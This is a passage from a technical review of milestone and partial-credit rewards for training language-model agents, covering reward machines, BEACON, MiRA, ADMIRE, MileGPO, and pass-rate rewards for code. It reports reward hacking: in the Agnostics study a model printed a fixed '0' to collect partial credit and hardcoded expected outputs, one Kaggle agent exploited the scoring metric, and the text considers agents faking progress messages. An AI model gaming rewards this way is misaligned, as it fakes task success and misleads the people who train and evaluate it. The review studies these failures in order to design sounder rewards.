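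Rewarding an agent for reaching the next milestone can make it learn faster at first but settle on a worse solution. This often happened in the same experiments with a hierarchical method that trains a separate sub-policy for each transition, with a bonus for causing that transition. In the office, the sub-policy for coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another one lies on a shorter route overall. In a task where a simulated cheetah runs back and forth between two points, the sub-policies ran at full speed into each turning point and overshot. They completed about six laps in 1,000 steps, while the learner with counterfactual experience slowed down in time and completed nine. The same learning algorithm without either method was no better than random after 30 million steps.

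A second cheetah task has a chain of checkpoints, with a large reward only at the last. The hierarchical method did best on it, reaching the end in under 90 steps. Running as fast as possible to each checkpoint is nearly the best policy for this task. Counterfactual experience helped only in some runs, because relabelling a step can't produce the large reward if the agent never reaches the last checkpoint.

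Automated shaping had weaker results. It helped Q-learning on the grids, with and without counterfactual experience, but made the hierarchical method worse in the office. It also lowered every method's performance when one network had to learn ten tasks that involved touching moving balls in the right order. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest that shaping encourages the agent to advance because waiting earns more reward in later states. Wiewiora's equivalence may also explain the gains on the grids. The Q-learners in these experiments started with an estimate of 2 for every action. In a task with a reward of 1 at the end, adding the negative potential has the same effect as starting from 2 − v(u), which is closer to the true value.

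Shaping from an automaton can help a neural network when the values are exact. Allchin (*When Does Reward Teach State?*, 2026) trained small recurrent networks to steer automata whose states they couldn't see. In one task, the reward depended on whether a sequence contained an even number of 1s. He then tested how well a simple classifier could read the automaton's state from the network. Without shaping, the classifier beat guessing the most common state by 20 percentage points for the best learner in his main comparison. The margin was 30 points when the potential was the exact chance of success. The shop machine's values are cruder because they assume the agent can trigger any event at will.

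### Automata written by language models

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) call specifying a reward machine and its event labels by hand "a daunting task". They infer the machine from recorded behaviour instead, though only in grid worlds. Other researchers ask a language model to write the machine.

In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to act as an expert on American traffic rules and turned its advice into an automaton for a simulated car. The automaton only guides the search for the true reward machine by ruling out event sequences that shouldn't earn a reward. If the agent gets a reward for a sequence the automaton ruled out, the program sends that sequence back to the language model and asks for a new automaton,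 up to a fixed number of times. The program ignores any automaton that contradicts the data. Training converged 30% faster in two case studies.

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write the reward machine, Python code for the event detectors and a plain-language description of each state. A second model criticises the drafts, and a person can check them. On three grid tasks with chains of keys and locked doors, a Q-learning agent with these machines earned nearly the maximum reward, while the same agent without them made no progress. The team also had open models write machines for 1,000 other tasks, and another language model judged the results. Larger models were more reliable, and Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than correct detector code.

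Parac and colleagues also found that detecting events was harder than writing the machine. Their language model wrote a machine equivalent to the expert's in 114 of 120 attempts, and in all 120 when it was given the expert's list of events. They trained the agents with the expert-written machines and used a vision-language model to detect events in images, so their training results mainly measure the effect of detector errors. On a task where a robot arm has to close a drawer and a window and lock both, the agent succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% when the detectors were perfect.

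The 53% success rate includes a correction for unreliable detectors. The method tracks the probability of each machine state, using measured error rates and rules such as "a drawer must be unlocked before it can open". Success was 16% when every detector label was treated as correct.

### Would this work for language-model agents?

Allchin argues that many agent tasks have a finite set of stages, including customer support, sequences of tool calls and the repair of multi-step forms. However, no known work published in 2025 or 2026 uses a reward machine to train a language-model agent. ARM-FM and RM-VLM use language models to build the reward, but the agents they train are separate networks that play games or control simulated robots. Allchin ran his tests on Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but only as a feasibility check, and the automaton was the hidden task rather than a guide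 for the agent.

A program can tell from the tool logs exactly when the shop agent fetched an order or wrote an exchange. Whether the customer confirmed is harder to detect, because "fine, but what about delivery?" may or may not count. A missed event does more harm here than on a flat list of four equal milestones, where it lowers the score by 0.25. If the machine misses the confirmation, it stays in Replacement, and the correct exchange then leads to Failed. With four required events and a 5% chance of missing each, the machine recognizes only about 81% of perfect rollouts.

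The designer also has to know the structure of the task. A finite-state machine can represent sequences, branches, loops and forbidden events, but it can't count beyond a fixed limit. The number of states also grows quickly when the order is flexible. If ten milestones can be completed in any order, the machine may need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to track which ones are done, whereas a checklist needs ten entries.

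A more serious problem is that the machine can miss valid solutions. Suppose the agent finds the cheapest chair first and fetches the order afterwards. The shop machine ignores the early search, so it stays in Order and gives a reward of 0, even though the customer agrees and the agent writes the correct exchange. The designer could add the missing route, but an agent that fixes software may find routes that nobody anticipated. It is safer to let the ordinary outcome check decide the final reward and use the machine only for the potential. An unexpected solution then still gets the full point, and the shaping rewards cancel over the rollout.

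Even a correct reward machine gives the agent no guidance until the first event occurs. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that potentials based on machine states provide no signal when events are rare. Their method learns to estimate progress towards each event from labelled recordings.

Some training methods for language-model agents use parts of the idea without a formal machine. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) trains agents that can operate a computer through its screen or through tools. It gives a bonus for a successful tool call that changes something, but only the first time the agent makes that call with those arguments, so the agent can't collect the bonus again by repeating the call. The reward program therefore has to keep a record of earlier calls.

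*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to automated shaping. It merges matching situations from a group of rollouts into a graph and gives each situation a potential of γᵈ, where d is the smallest number of steps from there to an observed success. Each action's reward is the change in potential, which the method compares with the rewards for other actions from the same situation. It doesn't sum these rewards over the rollout, so they don't cancel as they would in GRPO's whole-rollout advantages. On the ALFWorld household tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.0% for GRPO.

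The graph includes any route the agent finds, so nobody has to specify the valid orders in advance. But if every rollout fails, there is no success to measure distance from, so all the potentials are zero. A reward machine could still distinguish between those failed rollouts, because its distances come from the designer's description of the task.

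## Where do milestones come from?

Writing a reward machine by hand is impractical for thousands of training tasks, so researchers have looked for sources of milestones that take less work. Each source has to provide a list of milestones and a way to detect when the agent reaches each one.

| Source of the milestones | How they are checked | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events the environment already reports | Pattern matching on its responses | A hand-written detector for each environment | Many environments report nothing until the end |
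| A language model's plan, written before the attempt | A large model reads the rollout | Many model calls | Valid attempts can skip planned steps |
| Successful attempts, condensed by a language model | Text similarity between action and milestone | At least one success per task | Unsolved tasks have no milestones |
| Statistics over a group of rollouts | Matching of identical observations | Little beyond the rollouts | Common steps can look like useful ones |

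### Events the environment reports

BEACON, a method developed by Wang and colleagues, uses events in the environment as milestones. In ALFWorld, the simulator's replies show when the agent has picked up an object or finished heating it, and a program can detect these replies by pattern matching. ScienceWorld, a text simulation of scientific experiments, reports completed subgoals explicitly. In WebShop, a simulated store, the sequence of pages shows whether the agent is getting closer to the right product. BEACON needs no annotators or extra models, but someone has to write a detector for each environment.

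BEACON cuts each rollout into segments at its milestones. If a segment ends in a milestone, each of its turns gets the milestone reward times 0.95ᵈ, where d is the number of turns left before the milestone. Turns after the last milestone get no reward. The method then takes the average reward per turn for that segment among the rollouts that reached the same milestone, subtracts it from each turn's reward, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

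Suppose two agents pick up a mug, one in 3 turns and the other in 10, and the milestone is worth 1. Their average rewards per turn are 0.95 and 0.80, and the method subtracts the mean of these, 0.88, from each turn's reward. The fast agent's turns then get +0.03, +0.07 and +0.12. The slow agent's last three turns get the same values, and its first seven get negative ones, down to −0.25. This discourages wandering, but a useless turn just before the pick-up earns as much as a useful one. These values don't depend on whether the task succeeded, so they still provide a signal when every rollout in the group fails.

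With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, BEACON succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO and 86.1% for GiGPO, which compares actions that different rollouts took in the same state. BEACON also outperformed GRPO on WebShop (75.6% versus 56.8%) and ScienceWorld (45.3% versus 21.1%). With a 7-billion-parameter model, BEACON outperformed GRPO by 14 to 17 percentage points.

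To test whether the milestones themselves mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced or removed them.

| Milestones used with the 1.5-billion-parameter model | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Five random positions per rollout | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| Real milestones, half of them dropped | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| All real milestones | 91.4% | 75.6% |

Random cuts added about one point, which is too little to distinguish from noise with one training seed and 128 test samples. Real milestones kept more than half of their benefit when the detector missed half of them. Milestone rewards can therefore work when the detector misses some events, but not when the events are chosen arbitrarily.

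Even accurate milestones are a poor substitute for the task itself. When Wang and colleagues removed the GRPO advantage and trained only on the comparisons within segments, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%. They explain that this training can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. Success was still 67.9% on WebShop, where reaching the next page is closer to completing the purchase.

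### Adding events to a program

A machine-learning job may give no useful feedback until it ends. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to enter Kaggle data-science competitions. The agent writes a program that loads the data, trains a model and predicts the test labels. The final result alone doesn't show whether the program couldn't open the data file or only saved its predictions in the wrong place.

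Milestones can come from progress messages printed by the program itself. A frozen copy of the original language model inserts print statements into the agent's code, such as one that prints "loaded data" after the loading step. The system then runs the program and searches the terminal output for phrases that mark five stages: importing libraries, loading the data, building the model, training it and running it on the test data. A failed program starts at −10 and gains 0.1 for each phrase found, so one that fails after completing all five stages scores −9.5. A valid submission instead receives its competition score, with the sign flipped if lower scores are better. This score is generally between −1 and 1, far above any partial credit.

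The trained agent must not write these print statements, because printing "loaded data" is easier than loading data and would earn the same 0.1. The frozen copy receives no reward, so training can't teach it to insert misleading statements. But the search covers everything the program prints, including output from the agent's own code. The agent could learn the phrases, since about half its prompts ask it to improve an earlier solution and include that solution's terminal output. A random code that changes with every run would make the phrases harder to fake. Even a genuine message shows only that the program reached that line without crashing, and the data it loaded could still be wrong.

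Yang and colleagues tested the method on 12 tasks from the MLEBench benchmark. The best of 128 solutions from the trained model beat the best results of much larger prompted models on eight of the tasks, and scored 22% higher on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit, because the training also gave more weight to programs that take longer to run. The team also chose only tasks for which the untrained model could already produce a valid solution, so the results don't cover tasks where every attempt fails.

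### Plans written before the attempt

Where no such events exist, a language model can write the milestones from the task description. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a web task and the current page and asked it for subgoals. For the task of reviewing the to-do list on GitLab and opening the first item, the subgoals were to log in, go to the to-do page, review the list and open the item. After each step, Gemini also checked which subgoals the agent had completed. The training method, MiRA, turns these checks into a continuous progress score, trains a network to predict it, and adds 0.3 times each change in the prediction to the reward.

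With MiRA, a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters had a 43.0% success rate on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, which cover five kinds of website. WebRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method without subgoals, reached 35.1% with the same model, and MiRA without its progress network also reached about 35%. The full method beat WebRL by 13 points on GitLab and 14 on shop administration, but only matched it on the map site.

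That ablation shows that the subgoals helped but doesn't measure their quality, which the team tested separately by comparing subgoal completion with final success. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded. But 40% of successful attempts had not completed every subgoal, at least according to the checker.

The share of completed subgoals better distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. In a random pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the successful one has the higher share about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. These figures may be optimistic, because the team refined its prompts using this test and the attempts came from an agent already trained with MiRA.

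As with a reward machine, the agent gets no help until it reaches the first subgoal, which Wang, Gooding and colleagues acknowledge. With MiRA, about 21% of attempts got stuck midway, compared with 33% after supervised training alone, but the share that stopped at the wrong place or with the wrong answer rose to about 31%. The team suggests that the outcome reward encourages agents to finish even when unsure, and that the automatic judge doesn't always check the details of the answer.

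### Lists distilled from successful attempts

Another option is to take milestones from the agent's first successful attempt. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) does this with ADMIRE, a method for training agents to operate phone apps. When an agent first completes a task, GPT-4o reduces the attempt to a list of essential steps and replaces details such as names and dates with placeholders. After later successes, GPT-4o revises the list only if the new attempt shows a clearly better route. For example, if an agent learns to use the search bar instead of scrolling, the new list can drop the scrolling step.

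ADMIRE recognizes a milestone by comparing a description of the agent's current action with the next milestone on the list. A small language model called Sentence-BERT turns both into vectors, and a cosine similarity above 0.75 counts as a match. ADMIRE then moves on to the next milestone, so the agent can't get credit for milestones out of order. On 500 hand-labelled pairs, this matching was 81.3% accurate and took 11 seconds, while GPT-4o was 85.4% accurate and took about 780 seconds.

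The fixed order prevents some false matches but makes missed matches more harmful, because the agent can't earn later milestones until it matches the current one. The comparison also uses a description of the action, not the screen that follows it, so a tap that misses its button could still count as a match.

In a successful attempt, ADMIRE gives extra reward only to the steps that reach a milestone, so detours earn none. In a failed attempt that reaches k of K milestones, every step earns k/K, and the steps that reach a milestone earn up to 0.5 more. ADMIRE multiplies these rewards by a weight that starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% per epoch. A step in a failed attempt can thus earn at most 0.45 from milestones, well below the outcome reward of 1 for success. In the team's tests of the reward components, removing k/K from failed attempts hurt results the most.

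On the 116 phone tasks of AndroidWorld, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model succeeded 44.0% of the time when trained with ADMIRE and 39.7% with an outcome reward. When GPT-4o judged every step instead, success was 36.2%. A 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 31.0% of the time with ADMIRE and 26.7% with the outcome reward. For both models, the gain over the outcome reward was 4.3 points, or about five tasks.

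Zheng and colleagues also compared their revised lists with fixed lists written by people. Averaged over AndroidWorld and MobileMiniWob++ (a set of small web tasks), the 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% with the revised lists and 52.2% with the human ones. The smaller model scored 44.3% and 42.0%, respectively. The revised lists gave the larger model little advantage over the human ones, but they spared people from writing the lists.

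In one note-deletion task, agents trained on a fixed list rarely reached the last two of its four milestones, while agents with a revised list kept reaching all four. The team takes this as evidence that fixed lists stop matching what the agent does. But an agent will reach more milestones on a list revised to match its own successes, even if the revisions don't make it better at the task.

ADMIRE increased training time per epoch by 12.7% compared with the outcome reward, whereas having GPT-4o judge each step increased it by 132.8%. But ADMIRE has no milestones for a task until the agent has solved it. By the end of training, 7.3% of tasks still had none because no agent had ever solved them. These tasks needed partial credit most, since every attempt failed and the outcome reward gave the agent nothing to learn from. A plan written in advance is available from the first attempt, though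 it may describe a route that doesn't work.

ADMIRE and BEACON both trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. ADMIRE raised GRPO's success rate from 75.8% to 78.1%, and BEACON raised it from 72.8% to 91.4%. Exact events from the simulator may be better milestones than text matches, but the methods also distribute credit differently, so the source of the milestones may not explain the whole gap.

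### Common steps and useful steps

A step can appear in every successful attempt without contributing to any of them. If all the shop agents greet the customer, the greeting appears in every success and every failure, so it can't help predict which agents will succeed. A useful milestone raises the chance of success, and a necessary one is a step that no successful attempt can avoid. How often a step appears in successful attempts doesn't show whether it is useful or necessary.

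Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MileGPO*, look for milestones by comparing successes with failures. Like RewardFlow, their method builds a graph from a group of rollouts, here eight. Every state that a successful rollout passed through before the end is a candidate milestone. Apart from a small term for how well connected the state is, its score is

S(v) = max(p(v) − p, 0) + m(v),

where p(v) is the success rate of the rollouts that visited state v, p is the success rate of the whole group, and m(v) is the share of successful rollouts that visited v.

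Suppose two of the eight rollouts succeed. A page that all eight visited scores 0 + 1 = 1. A page visited by both successful rollouts and one failed rollout scores (0.67 − 0.25) + 1 = 1.42. The first page still gets 70% of the second page's score, purely because it is common.

MileGPO therefore checks each candidate again. It raises a candidate's score if entering the state brings the agent closer to a successful end, or if the action leading there succeeded more often than other actions from the same state. On ALFWorld, a candidate with no evidence of progress drops to zero. On WebShop, an unsupported candidate loses only half its score, and a page visited by at least half of the successful rollouts loses nothing, so a page can keep its full score merely because it is common.

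The method also looks for traps, which are states that appear only in failed rollouts and that either several rollouts reached or one kept returning to. Each step gets credit for moving towards a milestone and a smaller penalty for moving towards a trap. A group with no successes has no milestones, but the formulas still allow a penalty for repeatedly returning to the same states, so the group can still provide a training signal. MileGPO doesn't take credit back when an agent moves away from a milestone, and Qian and colleagues note that it may therefore change which policy is best.

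They compared MileGPO with GraphGPO, which relies only on each next state's distance from a successful end. Both used Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar settings | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, no milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| All candidates weighted equally | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Candidates weighted by score | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Scores adjusted by the second check | 94.6% | 78.6% |

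Treating every candidate alike did slightly worse than using no milestones at all. The scores helped mainly on WebShop, and the second check mainly on ALFWorld. The differences are small, and each result comes from a single training run. The GraphGPO paper had also reported 78.7% on WebShop for its own version, about the same as the full MileGPO.

A method can easily credit the wrong step, as two WebShop rollouts show. The agents had to buy a green shirt in a youth fit, size extra small, for less than $40. One searched with the right price limit, selected the colour, size and fit, and bought a $16.99 shirt after 28 turns, 22 of which left the product page unchanged. The other searched for shirts costing $40 to $50, opened the same shirt, and bought it after selecting the colour and size but not the youth fit. Its purchase scored 0.9, which counts as a failure.

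Both searches led to the same shirt at the same price, so the missing fit is a more likely reason for the failure than the price. Qian and colleagues present the example as a corrected price error because their scores favour the successful agent's search. The credit given to that search results from a mistake that happened later.

### Several valid routes

Like the shop's reward machine, a milestone list taken from one route can undervalue another. Suppose one phone agent opens a contact through the search bar and another through the menu, and both fail on the last step. If ADMIRE's list follows the search route, the first agent may earn 0.75 per step before weighting, while the second may earn nothing. Training then favours searching, even if the menu works just as well. ADMIRE can replace the list with a better one after a later success, but it keeps only one list per task. Checklists annotated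 from past dialogues carry the same risk if they record how one conversation happened to go.

BEACON doesn't use a fixed list of milestones, but it numbers them in the sequence each rollout reaches them. If one shop agent fetches the order second and another finds the replacement chair second, BEACON compares the two segments as if they ended in the same milestone. The agent whose second milestone takes longer to reach may then get negative advantages for good work. This matters less when the task forces a sequence, such as picking up an object before heating it. MileGPO can keep both routes in its graph, but a rarely used route gets less credit for coverage.

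With the instrumented programs, partial credit guides the agent only while its programs fail, which limits the damage. When the test score was the only reward, one of Yang and colleagues' agents stopped using machine learning. Its task was to extract the phrase that conveys a tweet's sentiment, and it wrote code that searched for phrases using the competition's own similarity measure. Yang and colleagues regard this as a poor solution and designed partial credit partly to steer agents away from it. But a program that trained no model would still earn a higher reward if it scored better, because a valid submission gets its real score whatever stages it went through.

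In the shop, a developer can work out which steps were needed by tracing each identifier in the final database entry back to the look-up that supplied it. The developer can then reward those look-ups, whatever order the agent made them in. The optional look-up of saved cards earns credit only if the agent uses a card it found there. The customer's confirmation leaves no identifier to trace, so it still needs a separate check.

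## Should a coding agent be rewarded for the share of tests it passes?

Programming tasks usually come with tests, so developers can give partial credit without defining milestones. The pass-rate reward is the share of tests that the submitted code passes, while the all-tests-pass reward is the usual outcome reward, 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. The pass rate takes almost no extra computation, since the tests have to run anyway, but the raw pass rate is a poor reward. On short programs it has not reliably beaten the all-tests-pass reward, and in one experiment with an agent that edits whole repositories, training with it left the agent worse than before. Rewards that correct the raw pass rate have done better, though the evidence is often a single training run.

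### What a test count hides

Several tests can check the same behaviour. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from pandas, a Python library for data tables. The agent had to make three internal classes trigger a deprecation warning, remove them from the visible namespace, and keep an existing function for building data blocks working.

| Tested behaviour | Tests | Patch A passes | Patch B passes |
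|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation warnings | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Namespace | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Block construction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other tests, which every patch passed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Patch A gets one of the three behaviours right and breaks a function that used to work, while patch B gets two right. But patch A scores higher, 0.78 to 0.67, because the suite repeats the warning check for each class.

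Tests of existing behaviour distort the count further. Fail-to-pass tests check the requested change and fail before the agent starts, while pass-to-pass tests check what already works and must keep passing. Most repositories have far more pass-to-pass tests. The dask bug that Hou and colleagues describe had 471 pass-to-pass tests and two fail-to-pass tests. An agent that changes nothing passes 471 of the 473 tests, or 99.6%. An agent that also gets one of the two fail-to-pass tests to pass scores 99.8%. An agent that fixes the whole bug but breaks three old tests scores 99.4%, less than the agent that changed nothing.

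GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would magnify these small differences if they were the only ones in the group. But one patch that breaks many tests is enough to keep them small. Suppose that, out of eight patches, four have no effect on the tests, three fix half the bug, and one fixes half the bug but breaks 50 old tests. The advantages are then about +0.35, +0.41 and −2.64 respectively, so training reinforces having no effect almost as strongly as fixing half the bug.

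Xu and colleagues measured the same imbalance in real training data. When the reward was the raw pass rate, the average loss for patches that broke more tests than they fixed was 3.7 times the average gain for patches that fixed more than they broke. When an agent was trained on the pass rate, 58% of all positive advantage went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged.

Easy tests are also the majority in contest problems, which have no old code to protect. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a test easy if more than 80% of a model's attempts pass it. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of programming exercises, over 90% of the tests were easy for the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B before training. The imbalance grew during training because the model learned to pass medium-difficulty tests.

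### Faster at first, but no better in the end

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of the two rewards in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models on 3,521 Python problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, with 16 attempts per problem and 768 updates, and changed only the reward. They used GRPO for all three models and also tried RLOO on one, which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

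The table shows results on 403 new problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all tests | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, all tests | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
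| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model improved faster at first when rewarded for the share of tests passed, but training that rewarded only passing every test caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplifies the differences between partly correct programs when few programs are fully correct, because it divides by the standard deviation.

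Pass@1 ended up about equal in three of the four comparisons and 2.2 points worse in the other. Pass@16 was about two points lower in all four. For the DeepSeek model with GRPO, that gap is only seven problems (231 solved against 224), so the consistent direction across all four is better evidence than any single difference.

The two GRPO-trained DeepSeek models solved nearly the same problems, although one was rewarded only for passing all tests and the other for its pass rate. If partial credit had helped the model learn to solve problems that were otherwise too hard, the two sets of solved problems should have differed more. The models agreed on 97% of the training problems, with both solving 2,650 and both failing 774. They agreed on 94% of the test problems. Of the 23 test problems that only one model solved, the model trained on all-tests-pass solved 15 and the one trained on the pass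 rate solved eight.

Two variants of the pass-rate reward did no better than all-tests-pass. One gave harder tests more weight and reached 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and all-tests-pass for the rest. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using all-tests-pass throughout, so the switch avoided the loss at pass@16 but brought no other improvement.

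These results concern single programs for contest-style problems. Li and colleagues did not test agents that work in a repository over many turns. The results may also differ for unit tests that check something other than code, such as AppWorld's tests of simulated phone apps.

### Why more signal didn't help

The pass rate did supply more signal. Among the groups whose rewards differed, 77.5% contained at least three different scores. To see which way this signal pushed the model, Li and colleagues took 392 problems where all 16 attempts had failed, made one small GRPO update from the pass rates, and measured whether a known correct solution had become more likely. On average, its likelihood barely changed, but it clearly rose when they added a rewritten version of the correct solution to the group.

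The comparison is somewhat uneven, because training on a rewritten solution will almost inevitably favour the original. The test also tracks only one correct program per problem, so it could miss progress towards a different one. The near-zero result is still consistent with the final scores, and an analysis of the failed programs points to a possible reason for it.

A language model compared each failed program with the correct solution and labeled it "helpful" or "harmful". Helpful programs were close to the solution and needed a small repair. Harmful ones used the wrong algorithm, were too slow, or relied on tricks that suited the tests. In 36.5% of the 318 groups that contained both kinds, the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. This share stayed between 29% and 37% with other prompts and a second judge.

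One problem asked for the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345, at each position in a grid. A program that multiplied everything together and then divided by each number passed 84% of the tests before the huge integers made it time out. Another program followed a workable approach but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. Rewarding the pass rate reinforced the first program, whose approach was a dead end, and penalized the second, which was easier to repair. In 57% of the 392 groups, at least one harmful program got a positive advantage while a helpful one got a negative advantage. That share depends heavily on the judge, and fell to between 22% and 27% when GPT-5.4 sorted the programs.

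### Credit for code that merely runs

Partial credit is most harmful when an agent can earn it without attempting the task. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write programs in languages that are rare in its training data, such as Lua and Fortran. In one experiment with Lua, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong answer.

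The model learned to collect the 0.2, often by ignoring the problem, writing a program that only printed a fixed string such as "0", and calling it a draft answer. During training, the average reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from correct programs. On held-out Codeforces problems, two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for the model trained without partial credit. On LiveCodeBench, they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%. The LiveCodeBench gap is less certain because two other runs without partial credit, on an earlier version of the training data, reached only 19.9% and 21.6%.

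Printing "0" gets a reward of 0.2 nearly every time. Suppose a real attempt solves the problem with probability p and, when it doesn't, crashes half the time, so that failed attempts average 0.1. The average reward for a real attempt is then p + 0.1(1 − p), which is below 0.2 whenever p is below about 11%. Printing "0" therefore gets more reward than a real attempt on the hardest problems, which are the ones partial credit is supposed to help with.

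Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving partial credit to programs that passed only the example tests shown in the problem. The model could earn this credit by writing the expected outputs directly into its code, so they dropped partial credit altogether. Rewarding the share of tests passed has the same weakness if a program can pass some tests by always giving the same answer, as it may when many of the answers are "yes" or "no".

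### Giving harder tests more weight

Wang and colleagues keep partial credit but change what each test is worth. Their method, VeRPO, first measures ρⱼ, the share of the group's attempts that pass test j. The test's weight is then

wⱼ = exp(−2ρⱼ) / (Nⱼ + δ), with Nⱼ = Σᵢ exp(−(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)² / 2σ²).

The numerator gives rarely passed tests more weight. Nⱼ is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, so dividing by it stops a large block of easy tests from outweighing a few hard ones. The width σ is half the standard deviation of the pass rates, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An attempt's partial credit is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes.

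The paper illustrates this with 100 easy tests, which 95% of attempts pass, and ten hard ones, which 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones.

| Score | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| Weighted by difficulty and divided by Nⱼ | 0.13 | 0.41 |

Extra weight for difficulty doesn't put B ahead by itself, because there are ten times as many easy tests. The division then puts B ahead. It is less clear that B should win, since it fails 50 tests that nearly every attempt passes. VeRPO assumes that rare successes are more informative. This is plausible, but the test results alone can't establish it.

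VeRPO also gives an outcome reward for passing the whole suite. This reward shrinks by 5% with each attempt the model uses. In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B had up to four attempts per problem and saw the test results after each one. The table shows its pass@1 on Codeforces problems, where ordinary GRPO with an all-tests-pass reward reached 31.6%.

| Partial credit | Used alone | With the outcome reward |
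|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7% |
| Raw pass rate | 29.4% | 35.8% |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 35.2% | 35.1% |
| Full VeRPO weights | 37.6% | 40.4% |

Rewarding the raw pass rate alone again did worse than rewarding only solutions that pass every test. Adding the pass rate to the outcome reward improved results by about one point, while adding VeRPO's full weights improved them by almost six. About three points of VeRPO's nine-point gain over GRPO came from its changes to the outcome reward and the advantage calculation, not from partial credit.

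A simpler correction is to make the last tests worth more than the first. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, run a problem's tests in order and compute

reward = (k / K)²,

where K is the total number of tests and k is the number the program passes before its first failure. With ten tests, a program that first fails on the tenth earns 0.81, and one that first fails on the sixth earns 0.25. A program that fails the third test earns 0.04 even if it would pass all the others. Going from nine tests to ten adds 0.19, while passing the first test adds only 0.01.

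On 167 LiveCodeBench problems, the four-billion-parameter model solved 62.7% before training. It reached 64.2% with a pass-or-fail reward, 68.2% with the fraction k/K, and 70.4% with that fraction squared. The order was the same on a newer set of 175 problems.

This result differs from that of Li and colleagues, whose four-billion-parameter model did worse with partial credit, but the two aren't directly comparable because k/K isn't the pass rate. It ignores everything after the first failure, so a slow program that fails on a large input early in the suite gets no credit for small inputs that come later. The training data also differed, since about half of the prompts asked the model to revise an earlier program. The pass-or-fail model had barely improved on its starting point, so part of the gap may be the early lead that partial credit also gave in the other study. The squared reward also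 depends on the order of the tests. It works as a series of stages if the suite runs from simple cases to demanding ones, but if the order is arbitrary, an early failure removes most of the credit.

### Grouping tests by what they catch

CodeLift applies the idea of weighting tests to agents that repair software in a repository. It uses the pass-or-fail results of all the patches in a group, usually eight, and merges tests that gave the same results on every patch. It also merges patches that passed the same tests. For each group of tests g,

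d_g = share of distinct patch behaviours that fail g,

w_g = d_g / (sum of d over all test groups).

A patch's score is the sum of the weights of the test groups it passes. Tests that every patch passes get a weight of zero until some patch breaks them. In the pandas example, the three warning tests merge into one group with a weight of 0.375. The namespace test also gets 0.375, and the block construction test gets 0.25. Patch A now scores 0.375 and patch B scores 0.625.

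In the dask example, the 50 broken tests merge into one group with a weight of 0.2. The fail-to-pass test that some patches pass also gets 0.2, and the one that no patch passes gets 0.6.

| Patches | Pass rate | Advantage from pass rate | CodeLift score | Advantage from CodeLift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with no effect | 99.6% | +0.35 | 0.2 | −0.77 |
| Three that fix half the bug | 99.8% | +0.41 | 0.4 | +1.29 |
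| One that fixes half and breaks 50 tests | 89.2% | −2.64 | 0.2 | −0.77 |

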